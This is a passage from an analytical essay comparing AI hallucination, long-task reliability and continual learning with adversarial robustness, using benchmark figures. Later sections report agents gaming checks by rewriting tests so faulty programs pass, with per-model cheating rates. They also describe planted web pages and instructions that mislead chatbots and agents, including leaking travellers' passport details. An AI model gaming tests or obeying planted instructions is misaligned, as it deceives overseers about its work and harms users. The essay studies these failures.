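by answering, which is more than 0 only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. At 90% confidence, answering earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average. At 75% it earns exactly nothing, and at 60% it loses 0.6. The model that guessed on all 40 unknown questions would now score 64 − 108 = −44, while the one that admitted ignorance would keep its 60 points.

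Developers can use the same rule as a reward in training. Under the usual marking, training strengthens any guess that has even a small chance of being right. With a penalty of 3, it strengthens answers that are right more than three times out of four and weakens the rest, so the model learns to decline instead of giving them. This works only as far as the model can distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Poorly chosen training can also increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and co-authors in which fine-tuning models on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it.

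Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few hallucination tests will not change developers' incentives while the main tests still reward guessing. The main rankings have begun to change, but only partly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, gives accuracy on factual questions 10% of the weight in its overall index and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. If the hallucination score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the guesser in the example would gain 0.4 index points from its four extra right answers and lose 5 points for its 36 false ones. So a weight of 5% can be enough to make guessing on that test lower a model's index score. It does not discourage guessing on the rest of the index, which includes tests of coding and scientific work. Artificial Analysis considers guessing more acceptable there, because an attempt at writing code can be worth making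 even if it might fail.

### A year of AA-Omniscience

The factual questions in this index come from a benchmark that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced in November of that year. It had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python programming, and tested the knowledge stored in a model. Its three measures are easy to confuse:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
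- The hallucination rate is the share of the questions *not* answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering only in part.
- The net score is the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

A hallucination rate of 70% therefore does not mean that 70% of a model's answers are false. A model with 68.4% accuracy fails to answer 31.6% of the questions correctly. If it gives a wrong answer to 70% of those, it gets about 22% of all the questions wrong (0.70 × 31.6%). These figures are very close to those of Claude Fable 5.1, the Anthropic model with the highest accuracy on a revised version of the benchmark in autumn 2026.

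The next table shows what happens to 100 typical questions. The numbers are calculated, with some rounding, from the accuracies, rates and net scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or answered in part | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
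| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the revised benchmark, at 4%, but it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. Google's stronger Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11%. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about 10 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones. The drop in right answers is probably due partly to Carbon's caution and partly to facts it never learned, but these figures cannot separate the two.

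Which of these models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If there is no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 easily scores highest. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, as with a threshold of 75%, Fable 5.1 scores about 2, Argon 42 and Carbon 44. If it loses 9 points, as with a threshold of 90%, Argon leads with about 29, followed by Carbon with 16 and Fable 5.1 with −130. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have declined more often if the instructions had included such a penalty.

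The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. If it learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 67%, even though it gives no more wrong answers than before. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), while its predecessor GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%, and this effect may be part of the reason for the increase. Conversely, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a page of results on the original questions, is the 1% of MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that almost never guesses.

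Scores on the benchmark rose substantially in its first year. At its launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score of those three, 4.8, and that the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had raised the record to 13. By late October 2026, Carbon had reached 54. Models score about 2 points lower, on average, on the revised questions than on the old ones, so the revision does not explain the rise.

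Models reached these higher scores in different ways. xAI's Grok 4, the most accurate model at the launch, had a hallucination rate of 64% and, by The Decoder's comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, an accuracy of about 40%, so it answered about 38% of the questions wrongly. A year later Fable 5.1 answered about 22% wrongly. Its hallucination rate was slightly higher than Grok 4's, so it made fewer errors by answering more questions correctly rather than by declining to answer a larger share of the rest.

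Google's models show that caution can improve on its own. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 54% of the questions right and 41% wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon got 50% right on the original benchmark and had a hallucination rate of 15%, so it got only 7.5% wrong. Knowledge had hardly changed, while wrong answers had fallen by more than four-fifths. Adversarial training took from 2017 to 2025 to cut the errors of image classifiers under attack by a little more than half, from 56% to 25%. (Argon's rate of 4% in the table comes from the revised questions, so its fall from 15% reflects a change in the test and not in the model.)

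### Searches, documents and long conversations

A short question with one correct answer is a relatively easy case. People also ask chatbots to write reports, summarise documents and discuss a subject at length, and these tasks give a chatbot many more chances to make a mistake.

The usual workaround is retrieval, in which a system looks up relevant documents and bases its answer on them. This helps with obscure facts, which are harder to recall than famous ones but no harder to read. Retrieval works best with a model that declines questions it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a company uses a search tool for every question a model declines, and the tool answers 90% of them correctly and 5% wrongly. Argon would decline 50 of 100 questions, and the combined system would get about 93 right and 4 or 5 wrong. Fable 5.1 would decline only 10, and the combined system would get 77 right and more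 than 22 wrong, even though Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly from memory. The company could avoid the problem by searching for every answer, but searches take time and money.

Retrieval works around the gap in a model's knowledge without closing it, and the model still has to know what to look for. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a programmer who asks about "MCP", which in context means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to systems with retrieval. When a search fails, the system must still either guess or admit that it doesn't know, and guessing still scores better under the usual marking.

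*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, requires models to cite sources and checks whether the sources support the models' claims. Even the best combination in the original results, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time. Later models may do considerably better, as they have on AA-Omniscience. But the result shows that models can cite real sources for false claims, an error readers are less likely to notice than an invented reference. Early errors in a long conversation can also affect later answers, much as errors accumulate over the steps of a long task.

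Recent models rarely invent references, but a law firm also needs every claim to match its source. Artificial Analysis tests models on legal work by comparing each piece of writing with the source documents, and gives no credit to any piece that contains a significant hallucination.

### The case that the problem persists

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has argued for years that they hallucinate because of how they are designed. In his view, a language model learns which words tend to go together and has no separate store of facts to check its sentences against. A larger model imitates text better but still has no such store, so he expects the problem to last until developers combine language models with other methods.

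A good deal of evidence supports Marcus. Years after ChatGPT's release, the model with the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience in October 2026 gave false answers to more than one in five hard questions. OpenAI's newest model guesses more readily than its predecessor. Retrieval, which comes closest to the separate store of facts that Marcus wants, is now standard practice.

The trends count against the stronger claim that this kind of model cannot learn to stop hallucinating. Gemini 4 Argon, also a language model, gave wrong answers to about 2% of the revised questions. Kalai and colleagues also dispute the explanation. Their bound does not depend on next-word prediction or the type of network, so any system that learned to imitate text from limited data would make similar errors. If they are right, a different design would still need more knowledge and a reason to admit ignorance, as the present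 one does.

Marcus could fairly object that a system that declines half of the questions avoids the problem instead of solving it. Carbon is a better counterexample than Argon, since it answers 58% of the questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly. No model in the table combines Fable 5.1's knowledge with Argon's caution, and a forecaster should set a threshold for both before predicting that one will. For example, "at least 65% right and at most 5% wrong on AA-Omniscience v1.1" would require Carbon to answer 7 more questions in every 100 correctly without making more errors. MiniCPM5-1B would already have fulfilled a forecast that mentioned only the hallucination rate.

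### The seven features

The table compares hallucination with adversarial robustness on the seven features that may have kept robustness unsolved. Its last column covers cases in which someone tries to make a model state a falsehood, for example by publishing a false web page for a chatbot to find.

| Feature | Ordinary questions | Someone tries to induce a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case target | Absent for most uses | Present |
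| Adapting opponent | Absent | Present |
| Unreliable measurement | Mild for short questions, worse for long texts | Present |
| Weak return to scale | Absent for knowledge, present for caution | Probably present |
| Cost to ordinary performance | Present, but users can reduce it | Present |
| Unclear standard of success | Absent for short questions, present for long texts | Depends on the falsehood |
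| Weak commercial demand | Mostly absent | Mostly absent |

The target for ordinary questions is a low average error rate. If Google removed half of Carbon's remaining errors at random, its wrong answers would fall from about 5% to 2.5% of the questions. There is also no opponent to undo the gain, since users don't respond to a model's improvement by seeking out questions it still gets wrong. These are the two clearest differences from adversarial robustness, where the worst-case target was the most likely cause of the long delay. A few uses, such as advice on drug doses, need a stricter standard.

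Hallucination is measured more reliably than defences against adversarial examples were. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated. But it had adjusted the new public set to match the private one, so the correlation is little evidence of whether developers had trained on the old public questions. To score long texts, somebody has to pick out every claim and decide whether a source supports it, and competent judges will sometimes disagree.

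Larger models tend to know more, but Artificial Analysis found at the launch that they were not always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a better net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because it guessed less. Scaling alone also leaves many facts that appear only once in the training text. Developers need another way to reduce guessing, and the fall in Google's error rate suggests that they have one.

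Hallucination most resembles adversarial robustness in that reducing it lowers ordinary performance. A cautious model gives fewer right answers, just as a robust classifier mislabels more ordinary pictures. However, a user can see when a model has declined to answer and can look elsewhere, whereas a classifier's extra mistakes are indistinguishable from its correct labels. The loss may also shrink as models learn more. Carbon, which appeared four weeks after Argon, gives 10 more right answers per 100 questions and only 2 or 3 more wrong ones.

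Companies have strong reasons to reduce hallucination, since customers who rely on a false answer may lose money or go to court. They also have a reason not to reduce it too far, because many customers prefer a confident answer to a refusal, at least until they discover it was wrong. This could explain why some of the best models still guess readily, although their developers may have put other improvements first.

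When someone deliberately tries to make a model state a falsehood, most of the features that made robustness hard return. Suppose a supplement seller publishes a dozen web pages describing the same invented clinical trial. A chatbot that would have declined to answer from memory now finds what looks like good evidence, so a rule to decline when confidence is low no longer protects it. If the developer blocks those pages, the seller can write others and test them on the same chatbot until one works. The seller can easily check whether the chatbot cites a particular trial, but would find it much harder to check whether a summary is slightly too favourable. AA-Omniscience contains no attacks of this kind, so Google's low error rates don't show how its models would handle them. The closest evidence is the 2026 contest with planted instructions, in which attackers eventually succeeded against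 every model.

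## Does reliability on long tasks resemble adversarial robustness?

An AI agent can fail at a long task without any attacker, because the task gives it many chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result, it will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>). But chance errors become rarer as agents improve, whereas an attacker looks for whichever errors remain, and this is probably the most important difference between long tasks and adversarial robustness. The length of software task that agents can complete has recently doubled about every four months.

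### How repair changes the arithmetic

The figure of 37% assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and that the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do any harm. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is then

$$\big(1-\varepsilon(1-r)\big)^n$$

An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes a 100-step task 61% of the time if it repairs half of its errors, and 90% of the time if it repairs nine in ten. Repairing nine in ten has the same effect as cutting the error rate to 0.1%. The travel agent that took a date from the wrong column could have caught its error by comparing the hotel's confirmation with the traveller's calendar, and changed the room before it booked the train.

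Agents have become better at adapting to their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of 31 failed runs by an agent based on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 failed runs by a later agent. The older agent tended to repeat actions that had already failed, while the later one was markedly better at adapting.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could carry out a long task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to add the matching numbers to a running total. Even small models were almost perfectly accurate on a single turn, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Accuracy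 fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the conversation already contained wrong answers. Making the models larger did not remove this effect of earlier mistakes, but models that reason before they answer did not show it. GPT-5 carried out more than a thousand steps in one reply.

The title refers to how single-step accuracy can understate progress on long tasks. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% has an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the second agent can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

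### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has tracked long tasks more closely than anyone else. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and usually takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs an agent on every task six times and fits a curve for the agent's success rate:

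$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task in human time, $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 50% and 80% time horizons off this curve. These horizons indicate how hard a task is but are a poor guide to how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

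In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. Progress has since sped up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimates the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

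By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, while the longest 80% horizon at around that time was only 1 hour and 10 minutes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecast much too conservative. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they would take people without timing anyone.

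The method has become even harder to apply to later models. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. According to a July 2026 eWeek report, the horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. R&D World quotes METR as saying that none of these numbers was a robust measurement.

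The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, including any caused by METR leaving out failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people. If it had, correcting for that might change the doubling time too.

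### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for these curves. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls with length in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

$$\text{success}=2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of eight hours has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains how an agent can do one day's work but not two, even if the second day is no harder than the first.

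The model also predicts how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed more often. For a success rate $p$, the horizon is $h$ multiplied by $\ln p/\ln 0.5$. The horizon is about a third of the half-life at 80% and 1/69 of it at 99%. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours could therefore do tasks of about ten minutes with 99% reliability.

If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow by a factor of 69 in about two years (6.1 doublings), so the agent's successors will do 12-hour tasks with 99% reliability about two years after it did them with 50%. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9% reliability, takes another 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months. Ord's own lags were longer, at roughly four years and then two more for each step, because the doubling time was then seven months. Reliability keeps improving in this model, whereas in the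 scaling law for image classifiers under attack, accuracy levelled off near 90% even with unlimited resources.

### Data that depart from the model

Ord's model fitted data from early 2025 fairly well but has done worse since. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was 0.25, a gap that noise in the data could explain. For a later AI model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times the recorded 1 hour and 10 minutes.

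*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that an analyst named Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve, $2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$, which is the same as Ord's when $\kappa$ equals 1. For the leading models, $\kappa$ was between 0.6 and 0.9, so success falls more slowly on long tasks than it would with a constant failure rate. Ord then gave up the original hypothesis, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

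An agent with a low $\kappa$ succeeds on very long tasks more often than its 50% horizon would suggest, but it also fails more often on short ones, which is a problem for anyone who needs high reliability. The next table extends four versions of the curve to 99% for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, assuming that horizons double every four months.

| Shape of the curve | 99% horizon | Lag behind the 50% horizon | Extra lag for 99.9% |
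|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (Ord) | 10 minutes | 24 months | 13 months |
| Hamilton's curve, κ = 0.9 | 6½ minutes | 27 months | 15 months |
| Hamilton's curve, κ = 0.6 | 37 seconds | 41 months | 22 months |
| METR's curve through 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80% | 19 seconds | 45 months | 22 months |

So the lag could be two years or nearly four, depending on which curve is used, and the data at 50% and 80% aren't enough to choose between them. The lower rows may be too pessimistic, because a few broken tasks would lower an agent's success rate on short tasks and make the curve look flatter than it is. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon for this reason, and because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. It expects the true trend at high reliability to be similar to the trends at 50% and 80%.

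The length of a task may also be a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A 99% horizon of a few minutes could grow very quickly at first and then more slowly, so a forecast based on either period would be misleading.

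### Why long tasks fail

Zhao proves that the falling curves can't show that agents fail less often per minute as they get further into a task. Hamilton's result seems to mean that they do, perhaps because they have understood the task by then, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern.

For example, suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest. It succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. If its failure rate were also the same across tasks, it would succeed on 7% of eight-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 29%, and nearly all of those successes are on the easier kind of task.

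Zhao also tested an assumption behind Ord's model, that the first half of a long task is no harder than the same work set as a short task. The tasks were chains of simple arithmetic in which each step started from the previous result. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 percentage points less accurate on the first 48 steps when Zhao doubled the chain to 96.

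Most of the loss on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the request, and very little from producing more answers. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the loss by splitting a job into parts and giving the agent only the information each part needs. Both models are far less capable than the leading ones, and arithmetic chains are artificial tasks, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a leading agent.

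### Has consistency kept pace?

A manager who delegates a job usually wants to know whether the agent will do it this time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that consistency had lagged behind accuracy up to early 2026. METR's data show that random variation between runs explains only some failures. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

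Zhao cites two other analyses of METR's runs that support the same conclusion. When an agent attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. The task length at which an agent succeeds on all four of its attempts half the time was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would have been four times shorter if Ord's model had held with the same half-life for every task.

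Agents are therefore more predictable in principle than their average scores suggest. An office that knew which tasks fell into the "always" third could give those to an agent and keep the rest. But it is hard to identify those tasks beforehand, and the agents in the reliability study were often poor at judging which ones they were. Running an agent twice and comparing the results helps with tasks where its results vary, but not with tasks it gets wrong the same way every time.

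### Ordinary work is harder than the benchmark

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives figures from OpenAI staff's use of agents. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

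In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data of this kind to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI agents. Extrapolating METR's chart gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, but Naam's comparison implies a horizon of about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

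The contrast is real but probably smaller than a factor of 133. The 26.7 hours is a projection from a general index of AI ability, and METR has not measured an 80% horizon that long. An 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to tasks that no agent could do, such as those that need a file it can't access, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. Suppose that one task in six is impossible whatever its length, and that Ord's model holds for the others. An agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would then have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, the same as Naam's figure. Without the impossible tasks, it would be more than 50 minutes. A modest number of impossible tasks could therefore easily make the results misleading, though this doesn't show that a sixth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible.

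Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by grading the work by hand in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and compared the results with the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to keep their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

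These are mostly failures of judgement, and compounding slips explain little of them. An agent that settles for its first idea could carry out every later step perfectly and still hand in poor work. Whether a forecast has come true also depends on the human standard it uses. Ord points out that in Kwa and colleagues' data, the human testers succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A forecast of human parity on METR's tasks may already have come true, but a forecast that AI would meet the standard of an experienced employee at Epoch AI has not.

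### When a check makes errors tolerable

An unreliable agent can produce reliable work if something catches its mistakes. Software tests run a program on cases with known answers, and a proof checker confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. Suppose an agent gets each step right only half the time, but a perfect check rejects every wrong attempt. If the agent can try each step up to 14 times, it will complete a 100-step job more than 99% of the time. This is one reason AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem before it could edit Patel's videos.

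However, the check has to be very good. If it passes one wrong attempt in twenty, about 5% of the accepted steps will be wrong no matter how many times the agent tries, and the chance that all 100 steps are right drops below 1%. The agent also has to be able to try again. A test can reject a faulty program before anyone uses it, but an agent can't undo emailing the wrong customer or paying the wrong supplier.

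Automatic checks help in training as well, because developers can reward an agent for every answer that passes. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When models were asked to design new AI tests for METR to use, they produced none that its staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

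An agent may also learn to satisfy the check without doing the job, for instance by rewriting a test so that a faulty program passes. On METR's tasks of more than eight hours, according to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measured how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The large difference between the two Google models suggests that developers can reduce cheating. Cheating also makes failures look like successes, which is a reason to distrust a long-task score unless somebody has read the transcripts.

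### The seven features

The table lists a verdict on each feature that may have kept robustness unsolved. Its last column covers agents that read web pages, emails or files that an attacker could have written.

| Feature | Agent works undisturbed | Agent reads hostile material |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case target | Absent, though the standard can be very strict | Present |
| Adapting opponent | Absent | Present |
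| Unreliable measurement | Present, and worse for longer tasks | Present |
| Weak return to scale | Absent for checkable work, uncertain for judgement | Mostly present |
| Cost to ordinary performance | Mild | Present |
| Unclear standard of success | Absent for checkable work, present for judgement | Depends on the harm |
| Weak commercial demand | Absent | Absent |

In Ord's model, removing a random half of an undisturbed agent's failures would double its half-life, whereas the same improvement could leave a classifier's robust accuracy at zero. This is the strongest reason to expect reliability on long tasks to develop differently from adversarial robustness. Some jobs need a failure rate so low that rare events dominate, as driverless cars did, and the lag for each further tenfold reduction then matters. But developers keep their progress on common errors when they turn to the rare ones.

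Larger models and more training have greatly improved performance on tasks that can be checked automatically. Adversarial robustness never had anything like a doubling every four months. For work that depends on judgement, the evidence covers less time and is much less encouraging, so a forecaster should treat the two kinds of work as separate gaps. The standard is also clearer for automatically checked tasks, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, while two editors can disagree about whether a video is good.

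Undisturbed agents most resemble the image classifiers of 2018 in how hard their performance is to measure. Cheating inflates scores, the longest tasks are few and expensive, and METR could not give a robust figure for one of 2026's leading models. Nearly all the errors in robustness research made defences look better than they were, as cheating does for agents. But flawed or impossible tasks make agents look worse, so it is harder to guess whether a published horizon is too long or too short.

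Careful agents cost more to run because repeated attempts and checks take time and computing power. But unlike robust classifiers, they don't do worse at ordinary work, and customers can pay for extra checks only on the jobs that need them. Companies also gain from partial progress. An agent that can finish a four-hour job instead of a two-hour one is worth more, so developers have a strong reason to keep improving reliability.

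This changes when an agent reads text written by an attacker. It then has the same weakness to planted instructions as any language model, and long tasks increase the danger because the agent reads more. If an agent resists 99.5% of planted instructions, about the best rate in the 2026 contest, and meets 20 of them in each long job, it will obey at least one in about 10% of jobs. Checking its work may not help, because an agent that has sent forty travellers' passport details to a stranger can still confirm that every hotel, train and flight is booked for the right dates.

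## Does continual learning resemble adversarial robustness?

Continual learning and adversarial robustness are both old problems that are hard to measure, but a model that learns only from trustworthy people has no opponent trying to make it fail. Developers can reduce hallucination and failures on long tasks gradually, whereas released models have no reliable way to turn months of experience into lasting skill. Continual learning may therefore improve little for years and then improve quickly once somebody finds a method.

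### Why released models stop learning

Developers often serve the same weights for months, as *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes. One reason is that serving users costs less when thousands of them share one set of weights. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 texts at once. A user with private weights might need over 100 times as much computing power for the same work. Safety is another reason, since tests before release are less informative about a model that changes every night.

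The oldest reason is catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network 17 sums involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it only on sums involving the number two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after about 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget the first list, but much more gradually.

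A model with only two weights shows why this can happen. Suppose a delivery firm predicts delays by adding some minutes for rain and some for rush hour. The model first trains on rainy rush hours, when deliveries run 10 minutes late, and learns to add 5 minutes for each. It then trains only on rainy afternoons outside rush hour, when nothing is late. This cuts the rain weight to 0 but leaves the rush-hour weight at 5, because none of the new examples involve rush hour. The model now predicts a 5-minute delay for a rainy rush hour instead of 10. Weights of 0 for rain and 10 for rush hour would fit both sets of examples, but training on the new examples alone can't raise the rush-hour weight.

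### The main remedies and their costs

The most dependable remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the delivery example, it would lead the model to the right weights of 0 and 10. But the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again, and may not have the right to store what customers typed. Some researchers instead have the network generate imitations of its old data, but how well this works depends on the quality of the imitations.

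Another approach protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. Both weights in the delivery model matter equally for the old task, so their $F_i$ are equal. If $\lambda$ and both $F_i$ are 1, and the loss is half the squared error, training on the rainy afternoons lowers the rain weight to 2.5 and leaves the rush-hour weight at 5. The model then predicts 7.5 minutes for a rainy rush hour and 2.5 for a rainy afternoon, each off by 2.5 minutes. It misses the perfect solution because the penalty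 treats each weight separately and doesn't account for how raising one could make up for lowering the other. A penalty that covered every pair of weights would solve this example, but a model with a billion weights has about half a billion billion pairs.

Developers can also freeze the old weights and add a few new ones for each task. New training then can't overwrite old skills, but the system grows with every task and has to pick the right added weights for each request. Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and store new information in a separate memory. Language-model agents do this when they keep notes or search a database of past work, but they have to store the right things and find them when they need them.

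Continual learning requires more than preventing forgetting, because a network can also lose its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Rich Sutton and colleagues showed in 2024 that ordinary networks trained on a long series of tasks learned new ones less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, preserved the ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a small share of little-used units to random values. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls forgetting curable because of the ideas behind this algorithm. But the study's main result concerned learning new tasks, not remembering old ones, and its networks were far smaller than today's language models.

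### A second long-lived precedent

Researchers identified catastrophic forgetting 24 years before they discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers. After 35 years of work on the problem, deep networks still "almost completely lack" the human ability to learn continually, according to the overview *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). A forecaster who expects slow progress on continual learning can therefore cite this history instead of robustness. The history also shows that a weakness can last for decades even when no attacker is exploiting it.

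That long record is less discouraging than it seems, because developers could usually train a new model on old and new data together instead, which was expensive but worked. Few companies needed a model that kept learning while in use until they began to use language models as agents.

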